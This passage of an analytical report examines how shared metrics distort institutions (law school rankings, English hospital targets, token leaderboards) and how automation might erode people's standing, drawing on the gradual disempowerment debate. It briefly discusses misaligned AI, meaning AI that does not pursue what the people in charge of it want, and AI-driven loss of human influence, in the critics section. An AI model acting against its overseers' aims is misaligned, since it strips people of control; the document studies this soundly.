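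Law school career offices used time they could have spent advising students to chase graduates for proof of employment. Any job counted as employment, including waiting tables, and some schools briefly hired their own graduates. But because schools published their employment figures, indebted graduates and campaigners were able to challenge them, and from 2012 the American Bar Association made schools report how many graduates had full-time, long-term jobs that required a law licence. This gave applicants more useful information than they had in the 1980s.

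In November 2022 the dean of Yale Law School, Heather Gerken, announced that Yale would stop sending data to the magazine, which had always ranked it first. Gerken objected that the ranking formula counted graduates on school-funded public-interest fellowships as unemployed, and that it rewarded schools for giving scholarships to high scorers rather than aid to students who needed it. Harvard withdrew the same day, and dozens of other schools followed in the next few months.

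The magazine still ranked the schools that left, using its own survey and the figures that the American Bar Association makes schools publish. Yale stayed first in the first list after the boycott, tied with Stanford. But the boycott did change the formula. The magazine began to count the fellowships as full employment, cut the weight of its surveys from 40% to 25% and of admission tests to 5%, and gave more than half of the total to graduates' jobs and bar exam results. Schools now have less reason to chase test scores. It is hard to tell how far this changed admissions, because the Supreme Court barred race-conscious admissions only a few months later.

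Yale could withdraw without much risk because its reputation didn't depend on the magazine. A caseworker who refused to appear on the benefits office's dashboard would have much less bargaining power.

### Running an institution on what can be checked

Law schools could in principle have sent in their figures and otherwise carried on as before. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, discusses this possibility in *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of how financial-style checking spread through British public services from the 1980s. An auditor who can't judge a lecture or a heart operation can still check whether the institution has a procedure and followed it. Institutions that want to pass therefore create procedures and keep records, and gradually organise their work around what an outsider can check. Power thought this could end in decoupling, where a few administrators produce the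 paperwork and shield everyone else from it, or in colonisation, where the auditors' priorities shape the professionals' daily decisions.

Sauder and Espeland argued in 2009 that law schools couldn't keep the rankings from affecting their work for long, because applicants, employers and university presidents all read the same list. VanZandt points out in *Review of Engines of Anxiety* that law faculties deplored the rankings but also used them to decide whom to hire.

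The best-known sentence on the subject comes from a 1997 essay by Marilyn Strathern, an anthropologist who studied audit in universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *The Tyranny of Transparency* (2000), Strathern argued that checking can replace trust in professional judgement. Much of what professionals know is tacit, so a manager who asks for everything in writing learns only the part that staff can write down. When staff see that the manager trusts the record more than their judgement, they put more of their effort into the record.

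An AI agent would do very well in such an institution because it can log every file it opens and attach a reason to every decision with almost no extra work, while the caseworker has to stop working to write a note. A complete log may well satisfy an auditor who checks only whether somebody followed the procedure, even though it doesn't show that the decision was right.

Checking replaced trust in professional judgement, but that trust wasn't always deserved. In the 1990s a children's heart surgery unit in Bristol had a very high death rate. According to *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), the hospital made no attempt to hide the evidence, but the deaths became a major scandal only later. The paper adds that the performance ratings the government introduced after the scandal would also have missed the high death rate.

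### Hospital targets in England

Bevan and Hood studied the star ratings that the English health service began publishing in 2001 for each hospital and ambulance trust. The ratings were based on about 50 kinds of target, a few of which mattered most. Managers whose trusts did badly risked public embarrassment and dismissal, so Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror". Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no such ratings, which makes them a useful comparison.

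| Target | Reported improvement | Evidence against the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients spend no more than four hours in the department | Share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | In 2004–05 the official share within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients surveyed reported it |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Some trusts managed only 40% in 1999–2000; by early 2003 the worst reached nearly 70% | A third of trusts had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes |
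| No long waits for planned admission | By March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited over a year, against 10% of those on lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland | Nine trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records |

Some of the gaming harmed patients. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years. Other hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances couldn't answer other calls. In the investigations Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures.

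Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the data. Their own figures suggest that a good part of it was genuine. In the patient surveys, the share who reported spending less than four hours in the emergency department rose from 69% to 77% in two years. The health policy writer Nicholas Timmins, whom LSE quotes, had "no doubt" that the approach worked on English waiting times.

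Later research is more favourable still. Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010) and concluded that the targets had shortened waits without any sign that hospitals neglected less closely watched work. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye found that the four-hour target distorted some medical decisions, for example by leading doctors to admit more patients, but also cut deaths by about 14% among the patients it affected.

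Waiting is itself bad for patients, so a hospital that really shortened its waits helped them even if its managers cared only about the target. But the benefits office can close a claim by wrongly rejecting it as well as by paying the right amount. Reactivity is therefore likely to do more damage there than it did in English emergency departments, unless the office also tracks whether its decisions were right.

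### Taking the score as one's own aim

*Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes people who start with rich and subtle values, enter a setting that offers a simplified and usually numerical version of them, and let that version take over their decisions. Someone might buy a fitness tracker to feel healthier and end up caring mainly about the number of steps. Nguyen is more concerned about people who stop seeing the difference between the measure and what they first valued than about a hospital manager who falsifies response times and knows the true figures. Surrogation, the mistake of managers who treat a measure as the strategy it is meant to represent, is closely related, but Nguyen's subject is what people want for themselves.

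Nguyen's explanation is that institutions need figures that mean the same thing everywhere, so that head office can add them up and compare them across hundreds of offices. Such figures leave out what only local people would understand, which makes them a poor guide to how one person should live or work. People who adopt them give up the chance to adjust their values to their own circumstances, and may not notice the loss because the figures are so clear.

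People can take up a simple goal without losing anything, like a runner who trains for a particular time and then forgets about it. Removing the reward would help distinguish people who game a metric from those who have adopted it as their own value. If the benefits office stopped publishing its league table, a caseworker who had been gaming it would go back to longer calls, but one who had come to value what it measured would keep the calls short.

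Nguyen's argument is conceptual and doesn't show how common value capture is. The law school interviews provide some evidence, since applicants came to see a school's rank as an expression of their own abilities. Journalists' reactions to online traffic figures were more mixed. In *Metrics at Work* (2020), the sociologist Angèle Christin compared two news websites that used the same kind of software. In New York, editors pursued traffic while many writers paid the figures little attention. In Paris, writers criticised the figures but kept checking them. The same numbers evidently affect people quite differently depending on what people think they show about them.

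Value capture would make the later steps of the proposed chain more likely. A caseworker who still cares whether the widower gets his money can tell the manager what the dashboard leaves out, but one who has come to care about closing cases instead would probably agree that the AI agent is better at the job.

### Contests over token use

Technology companies that wanted staff to use AI recently began to treat a high token count as a good sign, though it is a poor measure. Tokens are the pieces of text, about four characters each, that AI models read and write, and businesses usually pay by the token. Companies used this measure because tokens are easy to count.

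An employee at Meta built a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the heaviest token users titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that the top user's share could have cost more than $1.4 million. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported on it. Fortune (2026) reported that some staff at Amazon gave agents pointless tasks to climb a ranking called KiroRank, which Amazon closed on 29 May.

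Fear seems to have mattered as much as competition. A Microsoft engineer quoted by Gergely in *The Pulse* worried about appearing to use too little AI. The engineer asked AI questions the documentation already answered, had it build features only to throw them away, and gave it work that would have been much faster to do by hand. At Salesforce, which showed staff the minimum they were expected to spend on AI, developers looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone aimed 5% above last month's average, the average would rise by about 80% in a year.

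These accounts come from a handful of unnamed engineers, and *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence of inflated use as anecdotal. The paper's own study, which followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks, shows that token counts are a poor measure of output even without deliberate padding. When an engineer's spending doubled, the number of commits (saved changes to the code) rose by only about 10%. If that pattern held for larger increases, an engineer who spent ten times as much would make about 37% more commits and use more than seven times as many tokens on each.

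Not all of the rest is waste. In a separate survey at JetBrains, 89% of technical staff's evaluations of a coding agent mentioned using it that week for work other than writing code, such as research or planning. The study is also observational, and an engineer might use more tokens in a given week because the problem was harder. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using token spend only to track resources, if at all.

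Token use can distort a comparison between people and AI even though, unlike cases closed, it doesn't score them on the same scale. When the Microsoft engineer tries to protect their job by giving an agent a task that is faster to do by hand, the company's records show AI doing more of the work. An executive could conclude that the company needs fewer engineers.

Several companies changed their policies on employees' AI use within about a year. Duolingo had dropped AI use from its performance reviews by April (Munis, 2026, *‘I’m not going to force you’*). Uber capped tokens at $1,500 per employee per month after spending its 2026 AI budget in four months (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*). In September, Meta told engineers that it would no longer use token counts in evaluations, which relieved some staff, according to Gizmodo.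 Meta called this a clarification and maintained that it had never used labels such as "AI Native" in reviews, though some employees disagreed (Cornelißen, 2026, *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*).

How Meta used the figures is now disputed in court. About two dozen employees allege that its May layoffs penalised people on medical or parental leave, who could not build up AI use (Drecksler, 2026). Meta denies this.

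Amazon has kept its measures while conceding most of the criticism. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) describes an October memo in which the company's leaders told engineers, "We are all aware of how deeply flawed these metrics are." They argued that AI use had nonetheless tracked the results they cared about, and advised managers to look into both the lightest and the heaviest users. They also asked engineers to document where AI doesn't help, and to treat that as a finding rather than a failure. Shopify's hiring rule requires a team to prove that AI doesn't help before it can get a new post.

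Unlike the English hospital that cancelled follow-up eye appointments, these employers paid for the waste themselves, so they had a strong reason to correct it.

### From scored work to automated work

The fourth step in the proposed chain is a feedback loop. An institution standardises work in order to score it, and standardised work is easier to automate, so AI does better against people in the next comparison.

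Suppose a caseworker's 40-hour week contains 24 hours of work that the dashboard scores and 16 that it doesn't, and that AI could do 80% of the scored work and 20% of the rest. AI could then take over 22.4 hours, or 56% of the week. If the caseworker reacts to the dashboard by moving six hours from unscored to scored work, the figure rises to 26 hours, or 65%, without any improvement in AI. In general, moving x hours lets AI take over an extra

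x(a_s − a_u)

where a_s and a_u are the shares of scored and unscored work that AI can do. If those shares are equal, reactivity makes no difference to automation.

The loop may also slow itself down. Once AI has taken over those 26 hours, people have 14 left, 8 of them unscored. Unscored work has gone from a quarter of the caseworker's week to more than half of what remains. For the loop to repeat, AI has to improve, or the office has to standardise the phone calls and home visits as well.

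Work can also be standardised and then automated even when nobody wants to score it. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of enormous mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into simple steps, and 60 to 80 people only added and subtracted. De Prony divided the work this way to get it done quickly with people who knew little mathematics. Charles Babbage saw that a machine could replace the last group, and by the 1850s a Swedish machine was calculating and printing tables.

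There is no direct evidence for the whole loop, but call centres, translation and coding each provide part of it. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant. The assistant had learned from recorded conversations, and the company's performance data determined which agents it learned from most. Scoring the agents therefore helped to build software that could do part of their job. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and weaker agents began to write more like the strongest ones. The study did not find that the company then replaced agents, and they became less likely to quit.

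Translation comes closest to the full sequence. From the 1990s, translators' software split texts into segments, usually sentences, and gave each a percentage for how well it matched a stored translation. Agencies paid less for close matches. Organisations such as the European Commission later used their stored translations to train machine translation, and many agencies now pay translators a lower rate to correct a machine's draft. But IBM researchers had already trained an early system on translated proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which were not produced for scoring translators, so machine translation might have arrived almost as soon without the match percentages.

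For coding, Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of a company that ordered its engineers to double the number of code changes they merged. Output rose 2.09-fold, while AI spending rose at least twentyfold. The engineers evidently shifted a lot of work to AI to meet the target, but this doesn't show that the work had become simpler or that the company needed fewer engineers. Programmers had also been writing automatic tests for decades to catch their own mistakes. AI developers can use such tests to score and train their models, and this probably did more to automate coding than any ranking of programmers.

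Managers also choose how to organise the work that remains. In *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane studied a large American bank that began to process images of cheques instead of paper. Downstairs, where staff handled ordinary deposits, software read many of the amounts, and people typed in those it couldn't read. Upstairs, each clerk had handled one type of problem, such as overdrafts or stopped payments. The bank used the same technology to let one clerk handle all of a customer's problems, which made the job broader and harder to reduce to a single count.

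## From losing work to losing standing

The clerks upstairs at the bank kept their jobs because the bank still needed people to sort out customers' problems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what would happen if institutions stopped needing people for almost anything. They write about economies, states and cultures rather than single employers, but most of their argument also fits an office or a company:

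1. Large institutions currently serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep institutions that way partly through deliberate controls, such as votes, strikes and boycotts. They also do so without trying, because institutions need their labour, taxes and cooperation.
3. AI can do most of what institutions need people for, and competition will push institutions to use it.
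4. Once institutions need people less, votes and other deliberate controls also become weaker.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to influence governments.

They conclude that people could lose most of their influence even if no AI system ever tried to take power. In terms of the three parts of standing, an institution that stops needing people eventually stops listening to them and starts treating them as a cost.

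A good deal of historical evidence supports the second premise. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes and soldiers. Even a dictator relies on police officers to follow orders.

The fourth premise is less secure. Suppose that meeting a group's demand would cost an institution k. If it refuses, it loses w because people withdraw their work and f because of formal controls such as votes and lawsuits. It gives way if

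w + f > k

Suppose k is 10, w is 30 and f is 12, and AI then cuts w to 2. If f stays at 12, w + f is 14, which is still more than k, so the institution still gives way. But f may partly depend on w, since a court order has little force if nobody can make officials obey it. If f equals 3 + 0.3w, it starts at the same 12 but falls to 3.6. That brings w + f down to 5.6, which is less than k, so the institution refuses. Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment concerns how much f depends on w.

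American air traffic controllers provide a rough test, because the law barred them from striking in both 1970 and 1981. When about 3,000 of them called in sick in 1970, the government eventually negotiated. When about 13,000 went on strike in 1981, the government had a plan to keep many flights running with supervisors, military controllers and staff who stayed at work. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 strikers, and their union lost the right to represent controllers. The government needed the strikers less in 1981 and treated them far more harshly. Reagan might have taken a harder line anyway, so the comparison is only suggestive.

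### What the dashboard leaves out

In Kulveit and colleagues' argument, competition alone could drive institutions to replace people with AI, even without a shared metric. They also expect that an economy could appear to thrive "by traditional metrics" while people lose influence over it. A shared metric can create the same impression within one office by making each replacement look like a small improvement.

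Suppose caseworkers handle a share s of the benefits office's claims, AI agents handle the rest, and the agents could take on 25% more work at short notice. If the caseworkers walked out, the share of claims left waiting would be

s − 0.25(1 − s)

With no AI agents, a walkout by caseworkers stops all claims. When caseworkers handle half the claims, a walkout stops 37.5% of all claims, and when they handle a fifth, it stops none. If an office replaced 24 of its 30 caseworkers one at a time, the remaining six could no longer disrupt its work by walking out, even though they still handled a fifth of the claims. The dashboard would have recorded a similar saving for each replacement, but not the loss of bargaining power. Because software is easy to expand, this point could come much earlier in practice.

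The sceptic can fairly reply that the office's accounts would have shown the same savings without a dashboard. A manager could also keep listening to six people who have no power to disrupt anything. Kulveit and colleagues want institutions to measure human influence directly, for example by tracking what share of a company's major decisions AI systems make.

### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work, in most cases oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. These governments have less reason to educate their people or give them a say. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine based their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) on a comparison with these states. They expect governments and companies that get their income from the output of AI to have similar incentives.

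The evidence on oil is more limited than the comparison suggests. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over many decades in a 2011 study, found no general tendency for oil to turn democracies into dictatorships. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource revenues helped them industrialise, and that oil arguably financed decades of democracy in Venezuela. They suggest that the political curse may exist only in certain periods, such as after the price rises of the 1970s.

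Most of the reassuring examples are also weaker than they look. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) distinguishes countries that have plentiful resources from those that depend on them, and puts Australia, Canada and the United States in the first group. Norway is similar. It puts its oil revenue into a fund and spends only a small part each year, while most Norwegian adults work and pay high taxes. It was also a democracy long before it found oil. Norway's experience suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall, but the Norwegian state has always relied on its people's work and taxes.

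Kuwait is a harder test, because oil supplies most of its government's revenue. Over several decades, its elected parliament questioned ministers and forced some of them out, which is more than the rentier theory would predict. But the ruling emirs repeatedly suspended the parliament, most recently in 2024, and Kuwaitis couldn't stop them.

In Qatar, foreigners are most of the workforce. Citizens pay no income tax and receive free schooling, health care and often a secure government job, though they can't vote their rulers out. The migrants who build the roads and clean the offices have far fewer rights, even though the country couldn't run without them. How Qatar treats people depends more on citizenship than on usefulness, which suggests that institutions don't necessarily treat people as a mere cost once they stop needing their work. The citizens' comfort without political power is close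 to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay fairly well off but lose influence.

The comparison with oil states may understate the problem, because those states need human soldiers, police officers and clerks, and AI could eventually do much of that work too. It may also overstate the problem, because a ruler can seize an oil field fairly easily, whereas millions of people might own shares in AI companies.

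### Earning, childhood and old age

In *American Citizenship* (1991), the political theorist Judith Shklar argued that Americans had long tied standing to earning. She saw the vote and the opportunity to earn a living as the two marks of a full citizen. Both got their meaning from slavery, since slaves could neither vote nor keep the proceeds of their work. Shklar thought that people who lose their jobs also lose some of the public's respect, and that they have a claim on the government to help them find paid work.

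This supports the step from losing work to losing standing, but respect came from earning an independent living rather than from being useful. Slaves worked all their lives and plantation owners needed them badly, yet this did not earn them respect. The stigma of unemployment also depends on most other people having jobs, so it could be worse when a third of adults have lost their work than when nearly everyone has.

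Viviana Zelizer's history of American childhood, *Pricing the Priceless Child* (1985), describes a group that lost its economic value and became more precious. Between the 1870s and the 1930s, most children stopped earning money for their families. In 1896, a Georgia court awarded the parents of a two-year-old killed by a railway little more than burial costs, because the boy was too young to earn anything. In 1979, a New York jury awarded $750,000 to the parents of a three-year-old who died after fluoride treatment at a dental clinic, though raising him would have cost them money for years.

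Children gained affection and legal protection, but not a vote or much say in how adults ran their lives. Their parents also loved them, earned wages and could vote. No similar bond ties the benefits office to its caseworkers, so its former staff could expect much less from becoming economically useless.

Pensioners are a better comparison, because they have stopped working and still have political power. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell showed how Social Security, the American state pension, helped turn older people from one of the least politically active age groups into the most active. The pension gave them time, money and something to defend, and their votes then protected it.

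Past contributions help too. Franklin Roosevelt wanted workers to pay into Social Security so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program." But the protection is more political than legal. In 1960 the Supreme Court let the government stop paying Ephram Nestor, who had contributed for 19 years before the government deported him as a former Communist. The court held that workers have no property right in their future benefits.

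In the comments on Davidson (2025), *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit's paper, one of Kulveit's co-authors argues that most old people lose influence well before they die, as they become unemployed, out of touch and isolated from power. That may be true of influence over culture or inside a company, but it describes elections poorly.

If few people worked, these protections would probably fail at different times, starting with claims based on past contributions. If paid work largely ended in 2040, someone who turned 18 that year would never build up such a claim, and by 2110 hardly anyone alive would have one. Support for pensions also depends on workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. The owners of an AI company have no similar reason to expect to live on benefits one day.

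Parents would presumably still love their children, but this would protect a child only if the parents had money or influence. In principle, votes are the most durable protection, because people don't have to work to keep them. But votes would have to do far more than they do for pensioners today, protecting nearly the whole population without the help of strikes or workers' taxes.

Employees start with fewer of these protections. A dismissed caseworker may have a pension and a redundancy payment, but usually has no vote on how the office is run. Losing the job immediately ends nearly all of the caseworker's standing there. The slower process that Kulveit and colleagues describe applies to the staff who remain, and to former staff as citizens.

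### Experiments on regard for people

Working alongside AI might also change how managers and customers regard human staff. Two sets of experiments appear to point in opposite directions.

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, ran five preregistered experiments with 1,908 people online. They expected that when AI seems able to understand or feel emotions, people place it closer to humans, and that their view of humans then shifts towards the machine. In four of the experiments, they compared an AI system that seemed emotionally capable with one that didn't:

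| What participants saw | Outcome | Emotionally capable AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot dancing, or the same robot doing parkour (195 people) | Support for harsh treatment of workers, from 1 to 7 | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| A therapy program, or a basic survey tool (651 people, including a third group) | Tendency to see people in general as less than fully human, from 1 to 7 | 3.12 | 2.86 |
| An article on AI's emotional abilities, or on its emotional limits (280 people) | Chose an Amazon gift card after reading about conditions in its warehouses | 65% | 52% |
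| A virtual assistant that adapts to customers' emotions, or one that summarises their details (331 people) | Gave a 25-cent bonus to a fund for customer service workers' mental health | 37% | 50% |

The harsh treatment in the first experiment included replacing factory workers' meals with shakes and housing them in tiny capsule rooms. The third group in the therapy experiment read about a medical diagnosis program, which they saw as intelligent but incapable of feeling. Reading about it didn't make them see people as less human.

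In the remaining experiment, with 451 people, Kim and McGill used the same videos but told some participants that the robot also had infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray vision. When the robot had ordinary abilities, the dancing version again made people seem less human. When it had the extra senses, the dancing version made people seem more human. Kim and McGill explain that a machine with abilities so unlike a person's falls clearly outside the human category, so people notice the contrast instead.

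These are small effects, measured minutes after people watched a video or read a short text. Several of the results would turn up by chance one to four times in a hundred if there were no real effect, so other researchers need to replicate them. Kim and McGill's own three supplementary studies gave similar results. *Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports four related studies in which people who tended to attribute human qualities to objects also tended to deny those qualities to other people. This correlation doesn't establish which tendency causes the other.

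Kim and McGill did not test the effect of scoring. In two experiments, all participants rated an AI system and a person on the same scale, from 0 for a mindless object to 100 for a fully mature human, so the results can't show whether using the scale changed anyone's opinion. An AI agent that checks claims probably resembles the diagnosis program more than the therapy program, which suggests little harm to the caseworkers' image. The risk would be greater if the office gave the agent a sympathetic voice and had it comfort claimants.

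Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, reported a more hopeful result from six studies with about 3,000 people. They expected that thinking about robots would make the differences between human groups seem smaller. In one experiment, 323 people read either that robots were taking over more jobs or that this trend was largely a myth. Those who read about the rise of robots rejected fewer groups as neighbours, an average of 0.38 out of four, compared with 0.59 among those who read that it was largely a myth.

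In another experiment, 729 people divided bonuses among the workers of an imaginary community. When all the workers were human, Black workers received an average of $4.67 less than white workers. When some were robots, the gap was $1.29, too small to distinguish from zero.

One of the studies comes fairly close to testing a shared metric. Jackson and colleagues asked 599 people to rate members of other religions, races, nationalities and sexual orientations as possible doctors, politicians, managers, military commanders and partners for their children. Half of the participants also rated a humanoid robot for the same roles, and they rated the human groups almost eight points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did.

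Part of that increase may come from the scale itself. Most people would presumably rate a robot poorly as a son-in-law, and a very low score at one end can make everything else look better. On the benefits office's dashboard, the AI agent is at the top, so the same kind of contrast could make the caseworkers look worse.

The results also varied across the studies. In a fifth study, with 583 people, writing about robots had no overall effect on prejudice, though it led participants to identify with more groups. A sixth study, with 607 people, found the expected reduction in prejudice. Jackson and colleagues also gathered data from 37 countries, and those that had automated fastest over 42 years had become more prejudiced, partly because unemployment had risen. Thinking about robots in an online survey evidently affects people differently from losing jobs to automation.

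Later work has extended these findings more than it has repeated them. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* links people's experience of AI to how strongly they identify with humanity, but it relies on questionnaires. Xu, Li and colleagues found in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* that when people see robots as able to act for themselves, they treat that ability as less important to being human. If people adjust their idea of humanity this way, they might value caseworkers more for listening once AI agents close most of the cases.

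The two main sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they presented machines differently. Jackson and colleagues presented robots as outsiders, which gave people a reason to feel closer to one another, while Kim and McGill made AI seem more like a person. A shared score could make an AI agent seem more like a person by putting both in one category, but a ratio of 25 to 1 could also make it seem like a different kind of thing. To find out, researchers could show managers the same caseworker's record with or without an AI agent's figures beside it, then ask whether they would consult the caseworker about a change to the office.

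### Critics of gradual disempowerment

Davidson agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that states will have less reason to look after citizens whose labour has no economic value. But he disagrees about who would end up with power. He thinks it would probably go to a few people who own capital, run AI companies or lead governments. He thinks all humans would be likely to lose control only if AI were misaligned, meaning that it didn't pursue what the people in charge of it wanted. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

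It makes little difference to the caseworker and the widower whether the power they lose goes to a few rich people or to no one. But Davidson also gives reasons to think ordinary people could keep some of that power. Anyone who owned shares would receive part of the income from AI, and governments could tax the rest and give everyone capital to invest.

Kulveit replies that property is only as secure as the state that protects it, so people would depend even more on the state. Davidson asks why, since they already depend completely on it to protect what they own. One of Kulveit's co-authors responds that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses a pension may go hungry. Davidson is right that savings already depend on the state, but people who could no longer earn would have nothing else to fall back on if they lost them.

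Kulveit also doubts that formal power would remain real power. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects Britain's taxes in the name of a king who has no say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objects that British kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Parliament executed one and drove out another. The example still shows that an institution can keep a ruler's title long after the ruler has lost power. Similarly, a staff council could keep meeting after managers had stopped reading its minutes.

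Davidson's most practical objection is that a gradual loss gives people time to notice and respond. Shared metrics could matter most here, because people respond only to problems they can see. If every figure managers look at is improving, people may have lost much of their influence before anyone raises the problem.

More recently, *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026) argues that the theory relies on institutions currently serving people well enough for people to correct them when they go wrong. If they don't, much of the rest of the theory needs to be reconsidered. Kulveit and colleagues had already said they didn't think institutions satisfied people completely. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit also says that to the extent civilisation serves human interests, it does so mostly because humans are useful to it. The criticism still matters for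 any particular workplace, because AI can't make an office stop listening to its caseworkers if it never listened to them.

*Preconditions* also describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, who proposes that people could lose both their power and their ability to resist. Institutions give AI more of the work because people are slower, people get out of practice, and eventually they can't do the work well enough to challenge the AI. The benefits office could check for this by having its remaining caseworkers decide a sample of claims without AI every year and seeing whether they make more mistakes than in earlier years.

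## Who answers to the people an institution serves

If the benefits office wrongly refuses the widower's claim, its 96% accuracy is little comfort to him. He needs an explanation, a hearing from someone who can change the decision, and his money. Because the office's score covers all its claims together, it can rise while the office gets worse at dealing with the people it has wronged.

Suppose an office gets a share e of its claims wrong and later puts right a share k of those mistakes. The share of claimants it leaves wronged is

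e(1 − k)

An office run by caseworkers might get 8% of claims wrong but correct 60% of those mistakes, because claimants can phone someone who knows their file. That leaves 3.2% of claimants with a wrong decision. An automated office might get only 4% of claims wrong but correct just 10% of those mistakes, because few people work out how to object. That leaves 3.6% with a wrong decision, even though the office scores better on initial accuracy. To leave fewer claimants with a wrong decision than the caseworkers do, it would have to correct more than 20% of its mistakes.

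A high score on the individual steps of a process can also hide a much lower score on the whole process. In *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026), AI models reviewed 300 invented company projects, each of which had to pass several checks, such as legal and security reviews. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 95% of the individual checks right, but it got every check right on only 77% of projects. For DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, the figures were 74% and 25%. A benefits claim may also require checks on identity, income and housing, and a mistake in any of them can stop the payment.

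Somebody then has to answer for the mistake. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in healthcare, finance and management, distinguishes the authority to issue a decision from accountability for it, which means having to justify the decision or bear its consequences. The benefits office can give an AI agent the authority to refuse a claim, but it can't dismiss the agent or make it pay compensation, so accountability has to stay with the office and the people who run it, though those people may disagree.

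### The AI employee on the organisation chart

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether managers check work less carefully when they think an "AI employee" produced it. They first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About 31% said their company's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said the company lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow chart. At least one company that calls its AI a team member also scores it like one. An executive at this logistics company told the researchers that its agent "has KPIs [key performance indicators] it needs to hit—just like anyone else".

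About a week later, 857 of the managers returned for an experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents in which the researchers had planted errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budget reports. Within each field everyone saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied the stated author. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool. The others read that the documents came from an employee who reported to them, either an AI named ALEX-3 or a human named Alex.

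The main measure of accuracy was the F1 score. It combines precision (P), the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors, with recall (R), the share of the errors that the manager caught. Its usual form is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is low if either part is low, so a manager can't score well by flagging everything.

Across all the managers, the "AI employee" label had no significant effect on any main outcome. It did have an effect among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their charts. The March draft of the paper gives these figures for them:

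| Outcome | Told "AI tool" | Change when told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.44 | Down 0.07, or 16% |
| Asked for another review when asking could cost them money | 50% | Up 22 percentage points, or 44% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | Down 9 percentage points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | Up 8 percentage points |

The July version also puts the fall in error-catching at about 16%, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), in the *Harvard Business Review*, gave 18%. Two press articles, *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O'Donnell, 2026) and *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), made the result sound more general than it is by reporting the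 fall without mentioning that it appeared only in this subgroup.

The subgroup was small. It had about 190 managers, or roughly 60 for each stated author, if its members returned for the experiment at the same rate as everyone else. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026), a commentary on a later version of the paper, adds that the researchers had not registered this split in advance as their primary one. Companies that put AI on their charts also tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, though Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not explain the result. The effect is plausible, but other researchers should try to reproduce it, preferably in real offices.

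The extra requests for review were reasonable, because the experiment paid managers for requesting one if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and most had. In the March draft, managers in the subgroup who saw the "AI employee" label made better decisions about when to ask. But the experiment ended before anyone carried out the second review, so it can't show whether the errors would have reached a customer. Heil reports that the researchers call the pattern a "hot potato" effect. It would do the most damage in an office where the second reviewer assumes that the first one read the document properly.

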